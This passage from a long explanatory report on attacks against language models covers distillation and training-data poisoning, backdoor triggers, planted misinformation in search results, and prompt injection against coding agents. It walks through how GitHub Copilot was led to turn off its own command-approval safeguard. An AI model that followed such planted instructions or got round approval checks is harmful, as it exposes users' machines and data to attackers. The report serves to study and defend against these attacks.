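| Untargeted | 50 (0.5%) | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted | 50 (0.5%) | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Models trained on clean data never mentioned Gibble. The student's rate of 76.9% exceeded its teacher's 69.4% by less than the variation between runs, but the student also had a higher rate than its teacher in all three other pairings of Gemma and Qwen models. On new tasks, the student's rate was six times the teacher's, and in one pairing it was 29 times the teacher's, at 46.8% compared with 1.6%.

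The difference in the two models' training data probably explains much of this. In the untargeted version, 50 of the teacher's 10,000 examples contained advertisements. If the teacher's answers then contained advertisements at the measured rate of 69.2%, so did about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples, and the student could easily have learned to mention Gibble in answers generally.

The 0.25% figure also calls for caution. The teacher's clean examples came from different tasks than the student's, so the 25 poisoned examples seem to have been the teacher's only examples of the target task in that round of training. An attacker might have less success if the 25 examples were mixed with hundreds of honest review summaries.

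Chaudhari and colleagues tested six kinds of bias. The rates below are for targeted attacks with Gemma2-9B as the teacher and Qwen2-7B as the student.

| What the attacker planted | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for Gibble | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| A phishing link | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| American settings for children's poems | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes in summaries of recipe reviews | 46.8% | 72.4% |
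| Predictable random numbers in password code | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| An unverified library in code | 58.0% | 77.0% |

"Bias" here covers any habit of output that an attacker wants, and the last two rows are equally cases of planted insecure code.

Screening the training data did not help. A filter for unnatural text would have passed the poisoned answers, because a language model found them more predictable than the clean ones (a perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean answers). Detectors for toxic or prejudiced language found nothing unusual, and a model asked to score general bias gave poisoned and clean answers the same range of scores. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on standard knowledge tests. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest writing rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a review summary. That rule would catch recommendations for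 Gibble, but defenders would have to think of it before knowing what the attacker wants.

### Is flattering but true text an attack?

Suppose Brightwell sells its coffee machines through a marketplace where shopping assistants choose for people. It rewrites its product description to make the assistants more likely to choose its machines, while keeping every sentence true. Allouah and colleagues tested something very similar. They gave a model a product's features and its rivals' market shares, and told it to improve the description without inventing anything. Average market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

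These gains may have come from useful information that the new description added, in which case the model was right to change its choice, or from restating the same facts in words the model overweights. The experiment did not test which. Running the choice again with every product's facts stated in the same plain style would separate the two, because only the gains from wording would disappear.

Even a gain of the second kind is hard to call an attack, because marketplaces invite sellers to praise their goods. Brightwell seems best described as exploiting a bias without attacking anyone, as long as it writes openly and follows the marketplace's rules. Hidden text aimed only at the model would be an attack. The distinction matters less to the developer of the shopping assistant, because in both cases the buyer gets the worse machine and the same fix would prevent it.

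### Is a leading question an attack?

A user can elicit bias with a question that assumes a stereotype, such as why old people are so bad-tempered, if the model accepts the premise. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes a late 2024 test of cultural stereotypes in everyday use, run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Participants from across Asia questioned four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and regional languages. According to Campaign Asia, 54 experts produced 1,335 successful exploits in person, and a single prompt was enough in 86.1% of bias incidents. Most of these incidents therefore took little effort, but the percentage doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter stereotypes, because the participants were looking for them and their failed attempts aren't counted.

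Attackers can also spread a biased assumption over several turns. *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) describes conversations in which each question implicitly assumes a stereotype and the last asks the model to elaborate on it. Openly hostile wording makes the method less effective because models readily reject it.

Whether a prompt that draws out a biased answer is an attack depends on the intent of the person asking. A user who asks why old people are bad-tempered may sincerely believe that they are, in which case a biased answer is a failure of the model but not the result of an attack. An attacker may ask the same question to get a screenshot that embarrasses the company. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart, and it should give both the same answer, one that questions the assumption.

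It is also unclear whether such questions exploit prejudice. A model may repeat a stereotype because it learned it from its training data, or because it tends to accept the user's assumptions, a tendency that training can produce. Asking the opposite question would help distinguish the two. If the model explains just as readily why old people are so even-tempered, it is accepting the user's assumptions, and removing stereotypes from the training data would not fix that.

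## Attacks that introduce misinformation

An attack introduces misinformation when it gets a model to accept a false claim and then repeat it or act on it. A model accepts a claim if its answer to a sincere question states the claim as fact or takes it for granted. This definition doesn't depend on a theory of what models believe. In the Brightwell case, a simple example, the assistant treated a stranger's forum post as company policy and accepted that Brightwell offered a ten-year warranty, which it never did.

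Models also produce falsehoods when nobody has deceived them, either because a user asks for them or because the model makes things up. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and sells data about them, describes a demonstration of the first kind in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*. Leading models wrote disinformation on request for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Because the user wanted the false text, the fix is a rule about what the model may write.

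| What happens | Did someone deceive the model? | Does the model pass the claim off as true? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user orders a fake news story and gets it | No | No, the user knows it is false | Misuse |
| The model invents a court case | No | Yes | Error |
| A hidden instruction makes the model deny Einstein's Nobel Prize | No, someone gave it an order | Yes | Prompt injection |
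| The model repeats a planted story | Yes | Yes | Misinformation attack |

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model's false answer came from an attack or an ordinary error, because they can't see the text that led to it. That makes these attacks hard to count.

Attackers can feed a model false content through its training data, through documents it retrieves, or through the conversation. A falsehood in the training data can reach everyone who uses the model, while a planted document affects only people whose questions retrieve it. A lie told in conversation normally stays there unless the assistant saves it to memory.

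### False text in the training data

Training makes a model more likely to produce the kind of text it has seen, true or not. If many documents state that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy, the model becomes more likely to answer "yes" when someone asks. Accurate documents on the same drug pull the other way. Suppose f documents make the false claim and t documents make the true one. A model that simply reproduced those frequencies would repeat the falsehood with probability

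f / (f + t)

If an attacker adds 2,000 false articles to training data that has 200,000 accurate ones on the same subject, about 1% of the articles on that subject are false. If there are only 500 accurate articles, the false share is 80%. This share is only a rough guide to how often a model will repeat the false claim, because real models also respond to context and style, but it suggests that an attacker should pick an obscure subject.

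In the best-known experiment on planted falsehoods, a New York University team simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that developers often use for training (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to spread medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 articles, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, led to 4.8% more harmful content. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. This is less surprising given that a benchmark covering all of medicine will contain few questions on the subject the attacker chose.

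In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a much larger experiment on how little poisoned training data an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

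Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. A rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably broken. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For that model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

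Souly and colleagues planted a trigger phrase rather than a false belief, though news coverage of poisoning easily confuses these two results. A trigger phrase is rare by design, so clean documents hardly ever train the model to treat it differently. A false claim about vaccines has to compete with all the accurate information about vaccines in the training data.

| | Medical study | Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model |
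|---|---|---|
| What the attack planted | False medical claims | A phrase that sets off gibberish |
| Poisoned documents | 2,000 | 250 |
| Poisoned tokens | 1 million | 420,000 |
| Share of training data | 0.001% | 0.00016% |
| Effect | 4.8% more harmful content | Gibberish after the phrase |

The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but as expected, even a larger amount of poison had a weaker effect when the target was a belief. If the f / (f + t) approximation is even roughly right, the number of documents needed to plant a belief grows with the amount of accurate text on the subject, and the near-constant figure of 250 would not apply to beliefs. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. They also did not test whether their backdoor survives alignment training. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to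 German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Attackers with access to later stages of training, or to the model's files, have an easier job. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024) poisoned the data used for fine-tuning. As the share of poisoned data rose, the models' medical advice shifted further, but their benchmark scores stayed the same. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, without using poisoned data. The attack worked across a test set of 1,025 such facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

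Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that large volumes of published text can sway models comes from state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that government control of the press influences what models write about politics. Models were more positive about China's government and leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later reran the paper's memorisation test and found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates. These findings concern slant more than planted falsehoods, and the governments presumably wrote for human readers, but a government that wanted to influence models would already have the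 means.

### False documents in search results

Many assistants now search the web before they answer. Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, write the process in two steps:

R(q) → D = {d₁, …, dₖ}

M(q, D) → r

The search R takes the user's question q and returns a set D of k pages or snippets. The model M then writes the answer r from the question and those pages. A planted page p must therefore meet two conditions. The search has to return it, so that p is in D, and the model has to believe it, so that r states p's claim as fact. The attack's chance of success is

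P(retrieved) × P(believed, given retrieved)

A retrieval system returns only a fixed number of passages, so an attacker's page must outrank others to be included. A typical document store converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages closest to the question. A page that closely matches the wording of a question therefore has an advantage, but only for that question and similar ones. Web search engines also consider a site's reputation. The attacker's chances also depend on how many good pages compete for the same places. Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. An attacker can create one by inventing an event, since no honest page will mention it until someone publishes a denial.

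Whether a model treats a false web page as true depends on what other information it has. If the page describes an event from last week, the model's weights contain nothing that could contradict it. Other retrieved pages might contradict it, but an attacker can publish more than one page. NewsGuard's co-chief executive Steven Brill said the Pravda network published an average of about 18,000 articles for each false claim.

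Copying a page can help an attacker spread a false claim if the model mistakes the copies for independent reports. Suppose that a page making a certain claim is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true. Ten independent pages then multiply the odds that the claim is true by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which raises a probability of 1% to 91%. Ten copies of one page should only double the odds, which raises the probability to 2%, but a model that treats them as independent would still raise it to 91%.

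An audit of chatbots' answers about Russian disinformation gives a rough estimate of how often each condition is met. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), and four of those 34 (12%) used the link to support the false claim, which is 1% of all answers. The estimate is rough because a chatbot may read a page without citing it, but it suggests that most attempts failed at the first condition and most of the rest at the second.

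The 34 citations came in reply to narrow questions. Fourteen came from very specific prompts in an earlier NewsGuard report, and 20 from questions that Alyukov and colleagues based on claims found only in Pravda stories, such as details of alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

Ou and colleagues attack the retrieval step by rewording the question until the search returns a bad page, without changing the web itself. A model trained for the purpose writes questions that look innocent, a judge checks the cited pages, and the first model revises questions that failed. The program had a success rate of 80.5% against four commercial assistants. This result is stronger evidence about retrieval than about whether the assistants believe what they retrieve, because a citation to a harmful page counts as a success even if the answer itself is fine, and the harmful pages include hate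 speech as well as misinformation.

A company's own document store may be easier to attack than the open web. Brightwell's forum contains perhaps a few dozen posts on warranties, so a post added by an attacker has a good chance of being retrieved, and no search engine has ranked the posts by reputation. The posts also appear next to the official manuals in the model's context, which makes them seem more authoritative.

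### False premises in conversation

A customer who asks an assistant "What do I get under the March recall?" implies that there was a recall without saying so, and a direct answer would have to assume there was one. Researchers have found that models often go along with false assumptions about health and politics. A model can even comply with a medical request when it has the knowledge to reject the premise.

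A false premise in a question can do more damage when the assistant has web search, because the assistant may copy the premise into its search query. A search for the reasons behind an event favours pages that assume the event happened. A leading question therefore helps the assistant retrieve a planted document, which then seems to confirm the premise. One person can plant the page, and another who has only heard the rumour can ask the question that finds it.

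Models can resist false premises in a question. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. When NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six corrected the premise, NPR reports.

An attacker can also argue with the model over several turns, perhaps citing invented evidence. The whole conversation stays in the context, including the model's earlier concessions, and the next answer tends to be consistent with it. However, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually gets a better second answer.

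*Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "misinformation attack" in a different sense, for a method that inserts misleading text into a question. Another model drafts candidate texts, and the program keeps the one closest to a target it has calculated in advance. The attack succeeds if a previously correct answer becomes wrong. Success shows that the text confused the model, which is a weaker result than getting it to accept a particular falsehood.

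Lying to a chatbot usually harms only the liar, who gets a wrong answer. It can harm others when the system acts on the user's claims or publishes them. Brightwell's assistant can check whether there was a recall, but no document records whether the customer dropped the machine. For claims of that kind, the company has to ask for evidence, such as a photograph, or limit how much it pays out without verification.

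### Do chatbots repeat planted news?

In a March 2025 report, NewsGuard claimed that the Pravda network was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods. According to Axios' summary of the report, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots more than to sway people directly. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A month later, Alyukov and colleagues tested five of the same prompts and eight others. Only 21 of 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim.

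They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that the chatbots flagged as disinformation. These are serious faults in an audit, but the 5% figure is also unreliable. The 416 answers came from only 13 questions, so one or two bad questions could account for most of the 21 failures. Gemini had the highest failure rate, 13.5%, and was also the least consistent, with two sessions given the same question disagreeing about 17% of the time on average.

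NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The rate was 57% for Inflection's chatbot and 47% for Perplexity, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% in January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims.

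The 2025 audit used three kinds of prompt: neutral questions, leading questions, and malicious prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A person who writes a malicious prompt already wants the falsehood, so a chatbot that complies has not been misled. An overall rate that includes these prompts therefore can't show how often planted news misleads a model.

For an NPR test, NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and the researchers wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions in July 2026. They debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the 180 answers did not challenge it at all. The failure rate is therefore about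 7% or about 25%, depending on whether muddled answers count as failures.

Ordinary search did worse, failing on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with one good link and nine bad ones would have passed. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links did, and Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions where they appeared.

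Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That affects how many people will see a false answer more than whether the attack works, since the people most likely to ask about a planted story are those who have just come across it.

By far the largest audit appeared in December 2026. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a program that wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda narratives agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

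| Audit | Size | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025, as reported by Axios | Neutral, leading and malicious prompts | Answer contains false information | 35% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, 416 answers | Answer supports the false claim | 5% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions, 180 answers | No challenge at all, or anything short of a debunk | 7% or about 25% |
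| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions, nearly 90,000 answers | Answer agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro have the strongest evidence on Ukraine, and it suggests that the most alarming figures are wrong for that subject. Their findings may not apply to other subjects, because few get as much reliable coverage as the war in Ukraine, where gaps in that coverage are comparatively rare. In August 2025, six out of ten chatbots repeated an invented story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, according to The Decoder. Language also makes a difference. In another audit, chatbots repeated false claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, which NewsGuard attributes to the sources available in each language.

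Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the false answers better than manipulation does. The two explanations are compatible, because a void explains why the search returns a bad page, and an attacker may be the reason the page exists. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially. Their results count against the idea that the Pravda network's claims have entered the models' weights, because a model that had absorbed them in training should also repeat them when answering broad questions. An Institute for Strategic Dialogue audit, reported in Newswav's *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, is consistent with these results. Russian state sources appeared most often in answers about Ukraine's military recruitment, where 40% of Grok's answers cited at least one, and least often in answers about war crimes and refugees.

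### Why refusals give little protection

Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests that look dangerous, such as a request for a bomb recipe, which is recognisable from its wording. One of NPR's questions asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. Neither that question nor a number given in reply looks dangerous, and a false number looks just like a true one. To refuse only the false answers, the model would have to know which ones are false, and then it could give the right answer instead.

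A developer can have the model decline whole subjects, as many chatbots did with news and politics in 2024. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* notes that chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts that received false answers rose from 18% to 35%. Part of that rise came from answering more prompts. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of prompts, so answering all of them with the same accuracy would have produced false answers to 26% (18 out of 69). Assuming the declined questions were no harder than the others, the end of refusals accounts for about 8 of the 17 percentage points, and worse answers account for the remaining 9.

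A chatbot that won't discuss an election also withholds correct answers, a loss the audits don't measure. A narrower approach is to stop answering individual questions after someone reports them, though an attacker can always move on to a new story. Microsoft seems to have taken this approach with Bing, where the failed searches that NPR shared with the company no longer produce an AI summary.

### What checking sources can fix

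Excluding known propaganda sites from search results blocks the attack by keeping the model from retrieving their content. This seems feasible, since Gemini cited no Kremlin-linked domains in the audit by Greene and Shapiro. NewsGuard has tested a product that goes further by replacing articles that make a known false claim with NewsGuard's own rebuttal. The models then debunked the claims. But the rebuttal was the only material they had on the subject, so the test mostly showed that a model will repeat what it reads, which is the same weakness that attackers exploit.

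A list of bad sites doesn't help when a falsehood reaches the model through another source. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 17 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation did not use a Pravda link. Perplexity's version of the Moldovan story cited social media posts. Lawfare describes how a story can saturate fringe outlets and then spread more widely, and how an assistant that summarises the web then reinforces it.

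Checking the name of a source is not enough either. NPR's researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Opening the cited article would have exposed this, but the pages that assistants cite don't always support their statements. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited pages. Users also have no source to check when a falsehood comes from the model's weights.

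In a data void, even careful checking turns up nothing reliable to cite, so the assistant should say near the start of its answer that it could not confirm the story. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation of the French figures, but only in the sixth paragraph.

Checking the claim itself works better where a trustworthy record exists. In the *Nature Medicine* paper, researchers at NYU Langone compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The hospital reports that this caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models, wherever in training the error had entered. Brightwell could likewise check answers about its warranties against the terms it wrote.

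No such record exists for a news story on the day it appears. Fact-checkers build one afterwards. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on how much this helps. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had addressed. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which also attract more ordinary reporting, so that reporting probably explains some of the 17-point gap.

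## Attacks that inject malicious code

A false answer from a chatbot does harm only when someone acts on it. Hostile code does harm as soon as a computer runs it, often before anyone has read it. Writers on language models use "code injection" for three quite different attacks:

| Attack | How it works | Who runs the code | At Brightwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected command | The attacker's text leads the model to write a command, and connected software executes it | The system that contains the model | An order enquiry makes the assistant write a query for other people's records |
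| Hostile code suggestion | A coding model writes insecure or hostile code, because of tampered training or an error that the attacker exploits | Whoever uses the code | A developer asks for a refund form and gets one that loads a stranger's library |
| Hostile model file | A file that holds a model's weights also holds a program | The computer that loads the file | An employee downloads a free model for sorting email, and loading it installs spyware |

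Each of these attacks differs from prompt injection, which uses instructions in plain language and needs no code. The forum post that gets the assistant to send out order histories, for example, relies on an email function the assistant already has. An injected command usually starts with a prompt injection, but it also needs something that will execute what the model writes, such as a database or a command line. Hostile suggestions and hostile model files need not contain any instruction to the model.

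### Where the database comparison fails

The name comes from SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website asks for an order number, and its program inserts the visitor's text into a command that fetches the order. If the visitor types a number followed by a condition that every order satisfies, the database returns all of them, because nothing in the command marks which part the visitor wrote. Parameterised queries prevent this. David C notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

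At Brightwell, the customer's text can turn into commands in two places, the model's context and the database. The comparison holds for the database if the model only supplies an order number for a query that programmers wrote in advance. The model might still supply someone else's order number, so the software also has to check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

But Brightwell may want the model to write whole queries, so that it can answer questions nobody planned for. Parameterised queries don't help much then, because even a query for every customer's address reaches the database complete and well formed, from a trusted program, with no separate fragment to treat as a value.

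The model's context has no equivalent of a parameterised query, even when software labels text by its source. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, sends the system prompt, the user's question and tool results as separate messages, but the servers combine them into one text, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. Training a model to rank its sources does not guarantee protection, so David C advises designers to judge the possible damage by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

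### The GitHub Copilot flaw

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside VS Code. In agent mode it can edit a project's files and run commands in a terminal, and VS Code normally asks the user to approve each command. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found a way to switch the approvals off and reported it to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-53773. The attack described on Rehberger's blog, in Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, works like this:

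1. The attacker puts instructions for the model in a source code file. A web page, a GitHub issue (a bug report or request on a project's page) or the output of a tool would also do.
2. A developer asks Copilot about the file. Copilot follows the planted instructions and adds a line to the project's settings file. VS Code lets it edit files in the project without approval, and saves the edit to disk at once.
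3. The new line turns on a setting that approves every action automatically. This setting was experimental, but ordinary copies of VS Code included it.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's terminal command without asking. The planted text can specify different commands for different operating systems.

In the basic demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a common and harmless way to show that an attacker could run anything. Rehberger also got Copilot to download malware and connect the machine to a server that could control it remotely. A version written in invisible characters worked several times but was less reliable, and models often refused it.

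The attack had three causes: the model followed planted instructions, Copilot could edit files without the user's approval, and one of those files controlled whether Copilot needed approval for other actions. Fixing either of the last two would have stopped the attack, even if the model followed every planted instruction.

GitHub's security review found a variant that did not change the approval setting. A planted issue led Copilot to change the command that starts an external tool server. VS Code showed the edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but the file on disk had already changed and the editor had reloaded it, so the new command opened the calculator before the tester could respond.

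Microsoft released a fix in August 2025. It required users to turn on automatic approval explicitly, according to Maloyan and Namiot's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026). Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describes further changes released on 11 September. By default, the agent now had to ask before editing system folders, files outside the project and files whose names begin with a dot, which often hold settings. Microsoft also renamed the automatic approval setting and did not carry over users' earlier choices. Anyone who had turned it on, deliberately or not, had to turn it on again to keep using it, and saw a warning first.

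These changes may not have blocked every attack. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects public posts about the flaw, includes a November 2025 post in which a researcher reported bypassing the original fix. Microsoft had already patched the bypass as a separate flaw.

The CVE Program's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10 and classifies it as command injection, a failure to neutralise special elements in a command. That description suits SQL injection better, because Copilot wrote a valid setting that a filter for suspicious characters would not have caught. The record also lists only Visual Studio 2022, a different Microsoft product, as affected, so a company that relied on it alone could have overlooked its copies of VS Code.

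### Attacks on other coding assistants

In February 2026 someone released a tampered version of Cline, another coding assistant. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the attacker used a compromised token, a digital key that lets its holder publish new versions on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, when someone installed the tampered version. That version was available for about eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the token.

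Cline states that the release delivered no malicious code. The software the script installed was not malicious, but users had not agreed to the installation, and the same script could have installed anything.

*AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026), by the security company SafeDep, connects the theft to a language model. It reports that the researcher Adnan Khan found a prompt injection flaw in the automated system Cline used to sort incoming issues. If the attacker stole the token through this flaw, text in a public issue was enough to reach the computers of people who had never opened the issue. The attacker didn't need to deceive those people's models, because npm ran the script.

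Like Cline, other coding agents have let a model with access to secrets read text from strangers. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that a single malicious GitHub issue could trigger. The consequences included stolen credentials and commands run on the agents' host machines, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). All three companies released mitigations, but organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

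An attacker can also put malicious instructions in a file that the agent is supposed to follow. Many coding agents read project instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, and the VS Code release that tightened approvals in September 2025 also began loading such files automatically. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes one that the company Forever Security found in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

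Instruction files are a harder problem than forum posts because the agent should follow most of them. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have to decide whether a file's author had the authority to instruct it.

Maloyan and Namiot summarise a larger test of planted instruction files, with 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods. Attacks meant to maintain access succeeded least often, at 41%, and attacks meant to steal data succeeded most often, at 84%. These rates may not apply to newer models, but GitHub's review suggests that an early refusal is weak evidence that a model is safe. Models often ignored planted instructions until the reviewer reworded them, for example by adding a condition that happened to be true. The reviewer could reliably trick even Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted best.

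Searching a project for hostile code doesn't catch these attacks, since the hostile part may be written in English. Researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN programme showed that a repository with no obvious malicious code could lead Claude Code to give an attacker remote access (summarised in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection*, 2026).

### Teaching other models to import a library

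Attackers can also influence the code a model writes for other people. In their distillation experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues used training examples to plant a preference for an unverified library. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested whether such a preference can spread between models that train together.

In their set-up, several computers each train a model by reinforcement learning. For every problem, the computers write a group of answers and share them as text. Each computer then scores all the answers and trains its own model to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The training method, called GRPO, gives answer i the weight

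Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The same weight applies to every token of the answer, which is what makes the attack possible. Here the problems were mathematical, the answers were Python programs, and a program earned the full reward if it printed the right number. The attacker submitted correct programs that loaded an extra library for basic arithmetic. Training rewarded the line that loaded the library along with the rest.

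A short calculation shows why a minority can have so much influence. Suppose a fraction p of the answers are poisoned but correct, with a reward of 1, and every honest answer is wrong, with a reward of 0. Then μ = p and σ = √(p(1 − p)), and the poisoned answers have a combined weight of

p × (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

This value is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned, and is still 0.43 when a quarter are. The attacker's advantage shrinks as the honest models improve. If half of the honest models' answers are correct, the combined weight of the poisoned quarter falls to 0.19.

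Blagoev and colleagues used three honest models and one attacker, so a quarter of the answers were poisoned. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. Within 100 rounds of training, more than half of the honest models' programs used the attacker's library. An attack that planted a fixed phrase in answers to maths problems succeeded almost 100% of the time. The code attack did worse, partly because many programs didn't need the library's functions.

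The success rate probably understates how often the attacker's code would run. One program that counted as a failure loaded the library without using it, but loading a library in Python runs code from it. The attacker could also keep the library harmless during training and add the hostile code after people started using the models. However, the honest models' rewards fell noticeably during the code attack, which might have alerted someone.

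Two defences stopped the attack. One rejected any answer containing a token outside the 50 most likely at that point, which works only if every computer has the same model. The other used a separate 14-billion-parameter model as a judge and gave no reward to answers it classified as malicious. In a test on maths problems, this judge also rejected about a quarter of the good, honest solutions. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, for instance by jailbreaking the judge. They knew of no active system that pays strangers to take part in this kind of training.

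### Package names that models invent

An attacker can exploit a coding model's mistakes to spread malicious code without tampering with its training or its prompts. Programmers install shared code packages with a single command from registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask models programming questions, note the invented names, and register a malicious package under one of them. Any developer who then installs that package on a model's recommendation runs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

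The largest recent measurement is Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which put about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. It reused the questions from an earlier study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, so the two studies' results are comparable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small.

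| Study | Models | Invented share of packages mentioned |
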